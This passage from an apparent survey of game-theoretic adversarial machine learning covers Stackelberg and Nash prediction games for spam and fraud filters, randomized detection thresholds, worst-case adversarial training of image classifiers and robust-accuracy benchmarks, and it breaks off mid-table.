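Other researchers looked for a version of the game that a computer can solve exactly. Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020), found one in which the defender predicts a number and both sides have squared losses. Their data providers are self-interested rather than malicious. A wine seller, for example, may adjust a wine's measurements to get a better quality score. If the true score is y and the seller wants z, the seller picks the altered measurements x′ that minimize

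(w · x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖².

With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the prediction after the seller's best reply is

(w · x + αz) / (1 + α),

a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the seller wants. If w = (2, 1) and γ = 5, then α = 1 and the seller gets exactly halfway. A wine that would honestly score 5, from a seller who wants 8, ends up at 6.5. Larger weights in w, or a lower price γ, bring the prediction closer to 8.

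The defender must choose w so that these averages are close to the true scores. The problem is not convex, but Bishop and colleagues still found its global optimum. Their method guesses the lowest possible error, checks the guess by solving a large optimization problem, and keeps halving the range that must contain the answer. This took about 30 rounds in the tests reported in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Wang and colleagues showed that one round is enough and reduced that round to a much easier problem. For 1,000 examples with 2,000 features, the computing time fell from more than two hours to 0.37 seconds, plus 0.41 seconds to prepare the data.

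That preparation became the slowest part for larger problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided it with a change of variables:

u = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and v = (α − 1) / (α + 1).

These always satisfy ‖u‖² + v² = 1, so the pair (u, v) is a point on a sphere. The seller's altered prediction is also linear in u and v, which leaves an ordinary least-squares problem with the sphere as its only constraint. For 15,000 examples with 30,000 features, of which 0.1 percent were nonzero, the 2022 method took 0.24 seconds and the 2021 method took 18 minutes. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) halved the 2022 method's time on even sparser data of the same size. However, its solver was about three times slower than the 2022 method when there were three times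 as many examples as features.

All of these algorithms require squared losses and a linear predictor. The 2020 NeurIPS meta-review of Bishop and colleagues' paper raised the concern that this setting was fairly narrow. Squared loss suits a seller who wants a particular score, but it is an odd fit for a spammer, who only needs to score below the threshold and doesn't care how far below.

### What the defender must know about the attacker

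Faster algorithms don't help a defender that models the attacker incorrectly. The Stackelberg solution is optimal only if the attacker is rational, meaning it finds its lowest-cost reply to the filter. The defender must also know the attacker's costs to predict that reply. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, call this second requirement the common knowledge hypothesis. Their algorithms simulate the attacker improving its reply in small steps and calculate how the end result would change if the defender changed its filter. This works for many kinds of cost function, but the defender still has to specify the attacker's cost function, and the attacker must have a single best reply.

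The defender can misclassify messages if its estimate of ρ is too high or too low. In the earlier linear example with w = (2, 1), a defender that assumes ρ = 10 expects scores to fall by 0.5, so it may expect to block spam that scores 1.5. If ρ is actually 2.5, scores fall by 2 and the spam passes at −0.5. The defender may also overestimate how much senders will change their messages. It expects a legitimate message at 0.3 to drop to −0.2, but if the sender has never thought about spam filters, the message stays at 0.3 and the filter blocks it.

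Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 retraining method held up well in experiments where the real attacker differed from the modeled one in several ways. But the experiments don't show how inaccurate a defender's model of a new attacker can be before the method stops working well.

A defender might instead try to measure how the data respond to its filter without explaining why. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change the data they predict, treats Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction. The defender leads by choosing the filter's weights, and the attacker's best reply is represented as a function from those weights to the resulting data. In principle, the defender could estimate this function without knowing the attacker's costs, but it would have to deploy different filters, some of which would perform badly.

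Recent work on Stackelberg games with a finite number of actions keeps the costs but allows for a leader that doesn't know which follower it faces. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) explains that a leader that knows the follower's payoffs can predict the reply to any mixed strategy and efficiently compute its best commitment. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) covers followers whose types are random. Its methods may extend to types chosen by an adversary, but the paper leaves proving this as an open problem.

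Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who sees a clue about the follower's type, such as camera footage that helps a wildlife park predict what kind of intruder is coming. The leader knows what each type wants but has to learn which clues go with which types. Suppose three clues each belong to a different one of three types, and the leader scores 1 for choosing the defense that matches the type and 0 otherwise. If the leader chooses with equal probability among the types not yet ruled out, it loses an average of 2/3 of a point when the first clue appears, 1/2 when the second appears, and nothing after that. The total of 7/6 is the lowest achievable loss. Balcan and colleagues define a measure of difficulty that equals the lowest achievable loss for each game of this kind.

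They also construct a game in which the leader can never reliably learn to predict the follower's type but still plays perfectly, because the types it confuses call for the same defense. So a defender may only need to tell apart attackers that require different filters. But the result depends on knowing the payoffs of every possible type. The leader in the repeated game also learns the follower's true type after each round, while a defender that misses an attack may not know that one took place.

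## When both sides choose without seeing the other's choice

In the Stackelberg models, the attacker sees the filter before acting. This assumption is usually too pessimistic, because email providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defenses. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied a version in which both sides commit at the same time. The simultaneous version did about as well as the Stackelberg version on later spam, but it has a new problem because neither side has a known choice to respond to.

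### The Nash prediction game

The two cost functions are the same as in the Stackelberg prediction game, where λ sets the defender's penalty on large weights and ρ sets the attacker's penalty on large changes to messages. The attacker again stands for everyone who sends mail. At an equilibrium, the filter's weights minimize the defender's cost function given the altered messages, and those messages minimize the attacker's cost function given the weights.

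Brückner and colleagues argue that playing one's part of an equilibrium is rational only under four assumptions:

1. Both sides choose simultaneously.
2. Both know the two cost functions and every option open to each side.
3. Both try to keep their own costs as low as possible.
4. The game has exactly one equilibrium.

The first assumption fails if the attacker can find out about the filter, in which case the Stackelberg game applies again. The second is hard to meet. When Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate λ and ρ from mail slightly newer than the training set, they got close to the best λ. But ρ had almost no effect on accuracy for that mail, although it did affect accuracy for later mail.

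The fourth assumption is necessary because the two sides may play strategies from different equilibria. Suppose a provider can check for only one of two authentication tags, X or Y, and honest senders can attach only one. If both choose X, neither loses anything. If both choose Y, which is slower, each loses 1. If they choose differently, the filter blocks honest mail and each loses 10. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but if one side chooses X and the other chooses Y, both are worse off than in either equilibrium. In the prediction game, the loss from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

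### What existence and uniqueness require

Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists under three conditions. First, the losses must be convex and smooth, so that a slightly higher score never makes the loss jump. A spammer who cares only whether a message gets through violates this condition, since the loss jumps at the threshold. Second, the penalties on weights and changes must be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at no less than some fixed rate. Squared distance meets this condition, unlike a fixed penalty per added word. Third, each side's set of options must be compact (bounded and including its edges) and convex (containing every point between any two options).

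For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score. The logistic losses meet this condition. For a spam message with score z, the defender's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the attacker's is log(1 + eᶻ), and both have the second derivative eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ)². In a real contest, this means that as a spam message's score rises, further changes in the score must matter more to the spammer at exactly the rate they matter less to the provider. Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction. The two sides can still give individual messages different weights, as long as the penalty for changing one message doesn't depend on changes to the others. That may not hold for a spammer who sends thousands of messages from one template.

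The penalties must also be strong enough relative to the slopes of the losses:

λρ > τ² Σ dᵢaᵢ / (κ_D κ_A).

Here dᵢ and aᵢ are the weights that the defender and the attacker give to message i, and κ_D and κ_A are the minimum curvatures of their penalties. The number τ is the largest size the average of the two losses' slopes can reach. For the logistic game with equal weights, λρ ≥ 1 is enough. If changes carry little penalty for the attacker, so that ρ is only 0.5, the defender needs a λ of at least 2, which keeps the filter's weights small. This makes sense because old messages are a poor guide to future ones when senders can easily change what they send, so a filter that fits the old messages closely will do badly.

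The largest values of τ come from legitimate mail, where both sides want a low score and their slopes add up. On spam the two sides want opposite scores, so their slopes partly cancel. The risk of several equilibria therefore comes largely from the two sides' shared interests, as in the example with the tags.

In tests on 400 emails at a time, two algorithms always found the same equilibrium when the bound held, and also when λρ was a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

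### The flaw in the first proof

Brückner and Scheffer stated conditions for a unique equilibrium in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). Kanzow found a flaw in their proof in 2010, and the three then worked out a new proof, according to a 2011 preprint by Brückner and colleagues.

Both proofs use a list g that contains the slope of each side's cost with respect to its own choice. If z and z′ are two different combinations of choices, it is enough to show that

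(g(z) − g(z′)) · (z − z′) > 0.

At an equilibrium away from the edges of the option sets, every slope in g is zero. Two such equilibria would make the left side of the inequality zero, which is a contradiction. A similar argument covers equilibria at the edges.

The inequality holds if the matrix J of g's derivatives is positive definite, which means that vᵀJv is positive for every nonzero vector v. The 2009 proof relies on splitting J into a sum of two matrices whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts, but this doesn't guarantee that J is positive definite. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix B with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. A alone is not positive definite either, since v = (1, −1) gives vᵀAv = −2.

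The new proof splits J into three matrices. Equal curvature makes the first positive semidefinite, the bound on λρ makes the second positive definite, and the condition on the message weights makes the third positive semidefinite. For any nonzero vector v, vᵀJv is the sum of the values of vᵀMv for the three matrices M, so it is positive.

### The price of preparing for an attack

Brückner and colleagues also tested an equilibrium filter against two attackers, one who plays the equilibrium strategy and one who changes nothing. The table gives F-measures averaged over 100 repetitions on the email provider's messages.

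| | Attacker changes nothing | Attacker plays its equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium filter | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The equilibrium filter loses 0.033 if there is no attack and gains 0.013 if there is one, so by this measure it is worth using only if the defender thinks an attack is at least 72 percent likely. On the mailing-list messages, it loses only 0.003 without an attack and gains 0.018 with one, so a 14 percent chance of an attack is enough.

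### Randomizing the threshold

In the Nash prediction game, the defender chooses the weights of a filter whose general form is fixed. Dritsoula and colleagues let it choose any rule at all over a finite set of possible inputs. An object comes from an attacker with probability p. An attacker who chooses the input v earns a reward R(v) and loses c_d if the defender detects it. The defender's payoff is

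−(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (probability of flagging a harmless object),

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. Harmless objects follow a fixed distribution P_N that both sides know.

In this model, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. That assumption suits an app store that discovers malware after the app has made some money, but not a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them. In an invented example, a malicious app can show ads at a low, medium or high rate and earn 1, 2 or 3 before the store reviews it. A ban costs the app's owner 4 in future income, which the store gains because an honest app takes over the ad space. One app in five is malicious, and banning an honest app costs the store 2. The table shows the equilibrium.

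| Ad rate | Honest apps | Malicious apps | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| High | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The store gets these chances by banning apps with medium or high rates a quarter of the time, banning only those with high rates another quarter of the time, and otherwise banning nothing. A malicious app then earns 1 on average at any ad rate. Malicious apps use the medium and high rates each twice as often as honest apps do. This leaves the store indifferent between banning and not banning at those rates, because it loses 2 for each honest app it bans and gains 4 for each malicious one, and it bans two honest apps for every malicious one.

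The store loses 2 for each malicious app, 1 to the app's owner and 1 to false alarms. If it had to use one fixed rule that attackers could see, it would do best to ban only high rates, and it would lose 2.8.

In the general model, the defender's rules are all thresholds on the attacker's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues prove this by first showing that the payoffs depend on the defender's mix of rules only through the probability of detection for each input. They then show that at equilibrium this probability never falls as the reward rises, and that a mix of thresholds can produce any probabilities with this property. With n inputs, the defender therefore needs to consider at most n + 1 rules instead of 2^n.

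For rewards r₁ < r₂ < … and inputs whose chance of detection is strictly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium has the form

- defender's probability of using threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d,
- attacker's probability of choosing v = ((1 − p)/p) (c_fa/c_d) P_N(v),

with adjustments at the lowest threshold in use. One consequence is surprising. If honest apps almost never showed ads at the high rate, the store would still ban such apps only half the time, because malicious apps would avoid the high rate too.

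Dritsoula and colleagues compute every equilibrium by converting the game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria. They add the defender's loss from false alarms to the attacker's payoff, which doesn't change the attacker's behavior because the attacker has no influence on honest users. A linear program can solve the resulting game, but their own algorithm is simpler. The reward gaps determine most of the defender's probabilities, so the algorithm tries each possible lowest threshold and puts any leftover probability either on that threshold or on flagging nothing. It keeps the mix with the best payoff for the defender. If two mixes are equally good, every blend of them is also optimal. The attacker's probabilities follow from the formula above. Because the equilibria are those of a zero-sum game, the two sides can choose strategies from different equilibria and the result is still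 an equilibrium.

A defender can also use the model to estimate the value of a new sensor. In one numerical example, the defender of a network adds a second feature, the share of an agent's connection attempts that fail. The defender's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the change. Once the attacker adapts, the defender loses most of that gain, but the new equilibrium is still better for the defender than the old one.

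### When the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs

Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, object that a fraudster doesn't keep the money if the bank blocks the payment. In their model, an attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if the input v passes and loses Lᵢ(v) if the defender catches it. Both amounts can vary freely with v. The defender knows how likely each type is, but not which one it faces.

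Suppose the defender wants to hold type i to an average gain of Gᵢ. If it flags v with probability π(v), the attacker's average gain from v is Uᵢ(v) − π(v)(Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)). The lowest probability that keeps every type within its limit is

π(v) = the larger of 0 and maxᵢ [(Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v))].

So the defender has to find only one number, Gᵢ, for each type, however many inputs there are. Higher values of Gᵢ let attackers take more but cause fewer false alarms, and the best values minimize the total loss from both. To apply the rule, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and flags the input if π(v) is at least as large as that number.

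A linear program finds the best Gᵢ, but its size grows with the number of inputs, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Roussillon and Loiseau therefore estimate the Gᵢ from labeled examples. The defender doesn't need to know the distribution of harmless inputs or how common each type is, though it still has to know what each type would gain and lose. The chance of missing the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, but the theorem gives no rate, so a defender can't use it to work out how many examples are enough.

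An example applies the method to 284,807 card payments and a single type of fraudster, who gains the payment's amount, A, if it passes and nothing otherwise. For payments above G, the fraudster's expected gain, the probability of flagging reduces to 1 − G/A. When blocking a valid payment costs the bank 0.6 percent of its amount, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90 percent of the time, so G is about €70. When the cost is 7.4 percent, the bank flags the same payment only about 10 percent of the time, and G rises to about €630.

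### Camouflage patterns and decoys

An army that chooses between stripes, netting and plain paint doesn't meet the conditions of the Nash prediction game because its options don't form a convex set. A point halfway between two patterns in the classifier's feature space may not match any pattern a crew can paint. Brückner and colleagues suggest that a defender facing yes-or-no features could treat them as continuous. The resulting filter would typically be more cautious than the best one, but less cautious than one built for the worst case. A deep network also violates the convexity conditions on the defender's side, and results for such networks rely on other assumptions, such as that changes to the input are very small.

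When each side has a few separate options, the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, as in the two-detector game. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives another example, with two attack routes. If the defender protects the first route, the attacker would lose 1 by using it and gain 3 by using the second, so it uses only the second. The defender then wants to protect the second route, and the attacker switches back to the first.

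Randomizing restores convexity, because a fleet can have stripes on 60 percent of its trucks and netting on the other 40 percent, even if no single truck can combine them. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the prediction game by having each side choose a probability distribution. An equilibrium exists if each side's average cost is continuous and is quasi-convex in that side's own choice, which rules out separate valleys with a ridge between them. These conditions always hold when each side chooses probabilities over a finite list of patterns, because average cost is linear in each side's probabilities. But a linear cost has no curvature, so the paper's conditions for uniqueness fail. Unless the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one, the two sides may again choose strategies from different equilibria.

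The finite models therefore fit camouflage better. Roussillon and Loiseau's payoffs suit it better than those of Dritsoula and colleagues, because a truck destroyed on the way doesn't deliver its cargo. The defender would still need a good estimate of how much each disguise reduces the enemy's speed or load, which is much harder to get than the amount of a card payment.

Decoys are harder to model because both finite models assume that harmless objects follow a distribution the attacker can't influence. An army that sets out inflatable tanks deliberately changes that distribution and benefits from the false alarms. Adding the defender's losses from false alarms to the attacker's payoff would therefore change the attacker's behavior, so the step that reduced the game to a zero-sum one no longer works. The game would still be zero-sum if the attacker gained exactly what the defender lost from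 each false alarm, but that is unlikely, since a defender who wastes a missile on an inflatable tank also destroys the attacker's decoy. With finitely many options, an equilibrium in mixed strategies still exists, but the proof that simple thresholds are enough no longer applies.

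## Training against the worst case

The models described so far need estimates of what the attacker wants and what each change costs it. Researchers who work on image classifiers have mostly used neither estimate. They give the attacker a perturbation budget ε, treat every change within it as free and every larger change as impossible, and assume that the attacker picks the change that hurts the defender most.

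Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, write the adversarial risk of a classifier f in a form equivalent to

R(f) = E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ].

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, d the distance between them and y the true label. The average E runs over all inputs and labels. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of inputs that f already misclassifies or that the attacker can alter so that f misclassifies them. Finding the f with the lowest R(f) is a min-max problem, because the defender minimizes a loss that the attacker then maximizes. It is a zero-sum Stackelberg game, much like the worst-case version of the Stackelberg prediction game.

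The idea is older than deep learning. In 2002, Lanckriet and colleagues introduced the minimax probability machine, which uses only the mean and covariance of each class and minimizes the error under the worst distributions with those means and covariances. A year later, El Ghaoui and colleagues trained classifiers on interval data, where the defender knows only an upper and a lower bound for each measurement. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis let the adversary delete a fixed number of features from each input, such as words from a message. These methods dealt mainly with linear classifiers, for which a computer can solve the worst case exactly. In 2018, Madry and colleagues used adversarial training to apply the min-max problem to deep networks, where the computer has to search for the worst change and may not find it.

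### One training step

For images, the budget usually limits the change to each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker, which people rarely notice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical procedure. The computer takes a batch of training images and adds a small random change δ to each. It then updates δ ten times by the rule

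δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L)).

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the classifier's loss L. The rule moves every pixel by α = 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, and "clip" limits each pixel's total change to 8/255. The computer then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images and moves on to the next batch. With the ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

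In an invented example, a classifier gives an input with two features the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels it a threat if the score is positive. A threat at (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3, in steps of 0.2. It lowers x₁ and raises x₂, so the first step leads to (0.3, 0.4), where the score is 0.2. A full second step would lead to (0.1, 0.6), but the 0.3 limit stops it at (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.1 and the classifier misses the threat.

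The defender takes one step to lower the logistic loss at (0.2, 0.5), with a learning rate of 1. The weights change from (2, −1) to (2.105, −0.738), and the altered threat scores 0.05. The signs of the weights have not changed, so (0.2, 0.5) is still the attacker's best choice, and no change within the budget can now hide this threat. If the defender had trained on the original threat at (0.5, 0.2), the weights would have become (2.155, −0.938), and the altered threat would still have passed with a score of −0.04.

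### The error floor

Even the best possible classifier may make some errors, however well the defender trains. Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with a mean of −1.5 for harmless objects and 1.5 for threats, the standard deviation is 1 for both, and the two classes are equally common. Without an attacker, the best rule is to flag every reading above 0, which misclassifies 6.7 percent of objects.

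With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower every threat's reading by 0.5 and raise every harmless object's reading by 0.5. The mean readings are then 1 for threats and −1 for harmless objects, and the best possible rule for these distributions is wrong 15.9 percent of the time. A deeper network would not help, because the readings now overlap more. The attacker can do this much damage without seeing the classifier. It can't do more if the defender keeps the cut-off at 0, because the defender then misses a threat only if the original reading was below 0.5, which happens with probability 15.9 percent. A harmless object causes a false alarm with the same probability, so the value of the game is 15.9 percent.

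For attack budgets ε up to 1.5, the floor on the defender's error rate is Φ(ε − 1.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At ε = 1.5, the attacker can make the two distributions identical, and the defender can do no better than guess at random.

Pydi and Jog prove a general version of this result. The attacker can change each class's distribution by moving any part of it a distance of up to ε. The floor is the lowest error the defender could achieve against the worst pair of distributions the attacker can produce. Finding that pair is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

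For equally common classes, the calculation amounts to pairing objects from opposite classes. If two objects are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where the defender has to mislabel one of them. Suppose two tractors have engines at 50 and 58 degrees, and two tanks have engines at 62 and 75 degrees. With a budget of 2 degrees, the attacker can move the tractor at 58 and the tank at 62 to 60, so any detector mislabels at least one of the four vehicles, a minimum error of 25 percent. A budget of 6 degrees doesn't raise this minimum, because the tank at 75 is still too far from either tractor. With 8.5 degrees, the attacker can pair 50 with 62 and 58 with 75, which raises the minimum error to 50 percent. The minimum is zero only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart.

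With more than two classes, the attacker can sometimes move three or more objects to the same point. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes the attacker's problem as finding a single mass distribution, λ, that covers each altered class and has the smallest possible total. That total is the highest accuracy the defender can guarantee. For example, if the attacker can make three equally common classes look identical, the smallest total is 1/3, so every classifier is wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

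Earlier work had established a floor for the error rate. García Trillos and García Trillos extend it to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most networks use in training. Their floor lets a developer check how far a network's training loss is from the best that any model could reach. An exact calculation has to consider every group of classes that the attacker might merge, and ten classes form 1,023 groups. Leaving out the larger groups makes the calculation faster and still gives a valid floor, though it may be lower than the exact one. The calculation treats the available examples as the whole distribution, so the floor for new data is, on average, at least as high as the calculated one.

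### Losses that stand in for the error

A network in training may not reach the floor, partly because it minimizes cross-entropy, −log of the probability it assigns to the correct class, instead of the error. The error jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted label changes and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction for improvement. Cross-entropy changes smoothly and, suitably scaled, is never lower than the error, so a defender that pushes it close to zero also pushes the error close to zero.

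Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker has no such assurance, because raising an upper limit on the error does not necessarily raise the error. Suppose a network distinguishes ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes to the input. After the first change, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the label is still correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. After the second change, the correct class has a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, so the label is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first change and fails to cause an error.

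Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives in training. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the altered input that maximizes that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the input with the largest difference. That difference is positive exactly when the network makes an error. The defender then minimizes cross-entropy on the altered input. This makes the training problem no longer zero-sum, although the underlying contest over the error still is.

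In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, this attack was as strong as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The new training method also eliminated robust overfitting, in which a network gets worse at resisting attacks on new images as training continues. But it reached only about the same robust accuracy as ordinary adversarial training, so the attacker's objective probably explains little of the remaining error. The method needs nine searches per image for ten classes and 999 for a thousand. The proof that these searches find a successful attack whenever one exists assumes that each search finds the true maximum, which is not guaranteed for a deep network.

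With only two classes, the attacker's problem disappears, because a higher cross-entropy always means a lower score for the correct class relative to the other. The defender can still fail to minimize the worst-case error. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls a loss adversarially consistent if driving the worst-case loss to its minimum always drives the worst-case error to its minimum too. No convex loss, including cross-entropy, has this property for every distribution.

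A version of Frank's counterexample with engine temperatures shows how this can happen. Suppose that tanks and tractors both have temperatures spread evenly between 55 and 65 degrees and that the budget is 5 degrees. Temperature doesn't help distinguish them, so the best rule gives every vehicle the same label and has an error of 50 percent. Now suppose a detector gives a score of −0.01 to a reading of exactly 60 degrees and 0.01 to every other reading. Every tank can reach 60 degrees and pass as harmless, and every tractor can move away from 60 and trigger a false alarm. The error is 100 percent, yet the worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. As the two scores shrink toward zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100 percent.

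Frank considers such distributions atypical. For data with a probability density, a convex loss is consistent if some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs equally likely to come from either class. In the sensor example, that condition holds for a budget of 0.5 but fails for 1.5, where the classes become identical. Some non-convex losses are consistent for every distribution, but one of Frank's examples is flat for every misclassified input, so its gradient doesn't help the defender correct them. These results also assume the defender can choose any function, whereas a real network has a fixed architecture and its training may stop at a poor solution.

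### Attacks that miss the worst case

The search for the attacker's best change is approximate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the ten-step search misses the most harmful change to an image, the network never trains on it. The same problem affects testing, since a network that resists every known attack may fail against a new one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a 2021 defense that kept 71.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.2 percent once the testers added images designed to fool a related network.

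Checking every allowed change is NP-complete for common networks, so an exact check takes too long for large ones. A cheaper guarantee comes from limiting how fast a network's scores can change. If L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the scores and the change in the input that caused it, the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

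With scores of 2.0 and 0.6 and L = 1, that distance is 0.99. The usual estimate of L multiplies the constants of the network's layers. Ten layers that could each double a change give L = 1,024 and shrink the guaranteed distance to about 0.001. Developers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1 and train them to keep the scores far apart. The guarantee is only that the label won't change, so a network that misclassifies an image will give the same wrong label to every input within that distance.

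### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network scores 0 percent and the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues scores 44.0 percent. The best listed network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.7 percent after training on 300 million artificial images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher score for a network that the leaderboard does not include. They also beat the leaderboard's best score on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

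On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the top leaderboard model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) keeps 62.1 percent accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows this result and the two by Wu and colleagues, all measured under AutoAttack.

| Images | Budget per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.0% | 95.8% |
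| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.1% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The ImageNet figure may be too high, because the same technique lost more than two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when testers adapted the attack to it. However, very large networks trained on web-scale image collections have scored higher outside the leaderboard.

Progress has slowed. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports an improvement from 67.3 to 67.9 percent for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited computing power, and that current methods would need about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips to reach that level. In their small study, people also scored about 90 percent on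 the attacked images. The attack budget of 8/255 was enough to make roughly one image in ten no longer resemble its label, so part of the measured error is a fault of the test.

Robust networks are also worse at labeling unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

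### Attackers with their own aims

This drawback affects every image, so it matters whether real attackers are as hostile as the model assumes. A spammer, for example, gains nothing from false alarms. In Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, a filter built for the worst case did clearly worse on later spam than one built for a more moderate opponent. Adversarial risk also lets the attacker alter harmless objects, which a spammer or a tank crew usually can't do. In the sensor example, if only the threats can move, a budget of 0.5 raises the lowest possible error to 10.6 percent instead of 15.9 percent, and the attacker needs a budget of 3 to raise it to 50 percent.

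The usual argument for training against the worst case is that the defender seldom knows what the attacker wants. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues, for instance, worked well only against a spammer who did not foresee it. A bound on adversarial risk holds for every attacker that stays within the budget, whatever its aims, including an army that sets out decoys to cause false alarms. It also holds for accidental changes within the budget.

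In the sensor example, a defender that expects only threats to move should lower its cut-off from 0 to −0.25. This reduces its error from 11.3 to 10.6 percent if the defender is right, but raises it from 15.9 to 16.6 percent if the attacker also alters harmless objects. The difference is only 0.7 percentage points either way, so the worst-case rule is a sensible choice unless the defender is fairly sure of its guess. The case for that rule is weaker on ImageNet, where robustness reduces accuracy far more and the defender may face few attacks.

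A defender who trains against the worst case still has to guess what the attacker can do. García Trillos and García Trillos allow the fixed budget to be replaced with a penalty that grows with the size of the change, but the defender then has to estimate that penalty. A budget of 8/255 fits an attacker who edits an image file without anyone noticing. A crew that paints stripes on a truck changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels and doesn't mind if people see the stripes, so a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a classifier would recognize the truck.

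## Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether randomizing helps

The two-detector game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and the defender raised its guaranteed detection rate from 0.4 to 0.608 by randomizing. The sensor example in the last section has a pure equilibrium, and its defender would gain nothing by randomizing. In that equilibrium, the attacker shifts every reading by its full budget and the defender keeps its cut-off at 0.

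General theorems seem to conflict on whether a pure equilibrium exists. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that none exists, while Pydi and Jog proved that one does. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that a mixed equilibrium always exists, at least approximately. All three theorems concern zero-sum games in which the attacker has a perturbation budget, but the games differ in the defender's options and the attacker's costs.

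| | Defender chooses | Attacker chooses | Cost of a change within the budget | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | One classifier, given by the sign of a continuous function | A new position for each input | A small penalty | No pure one |
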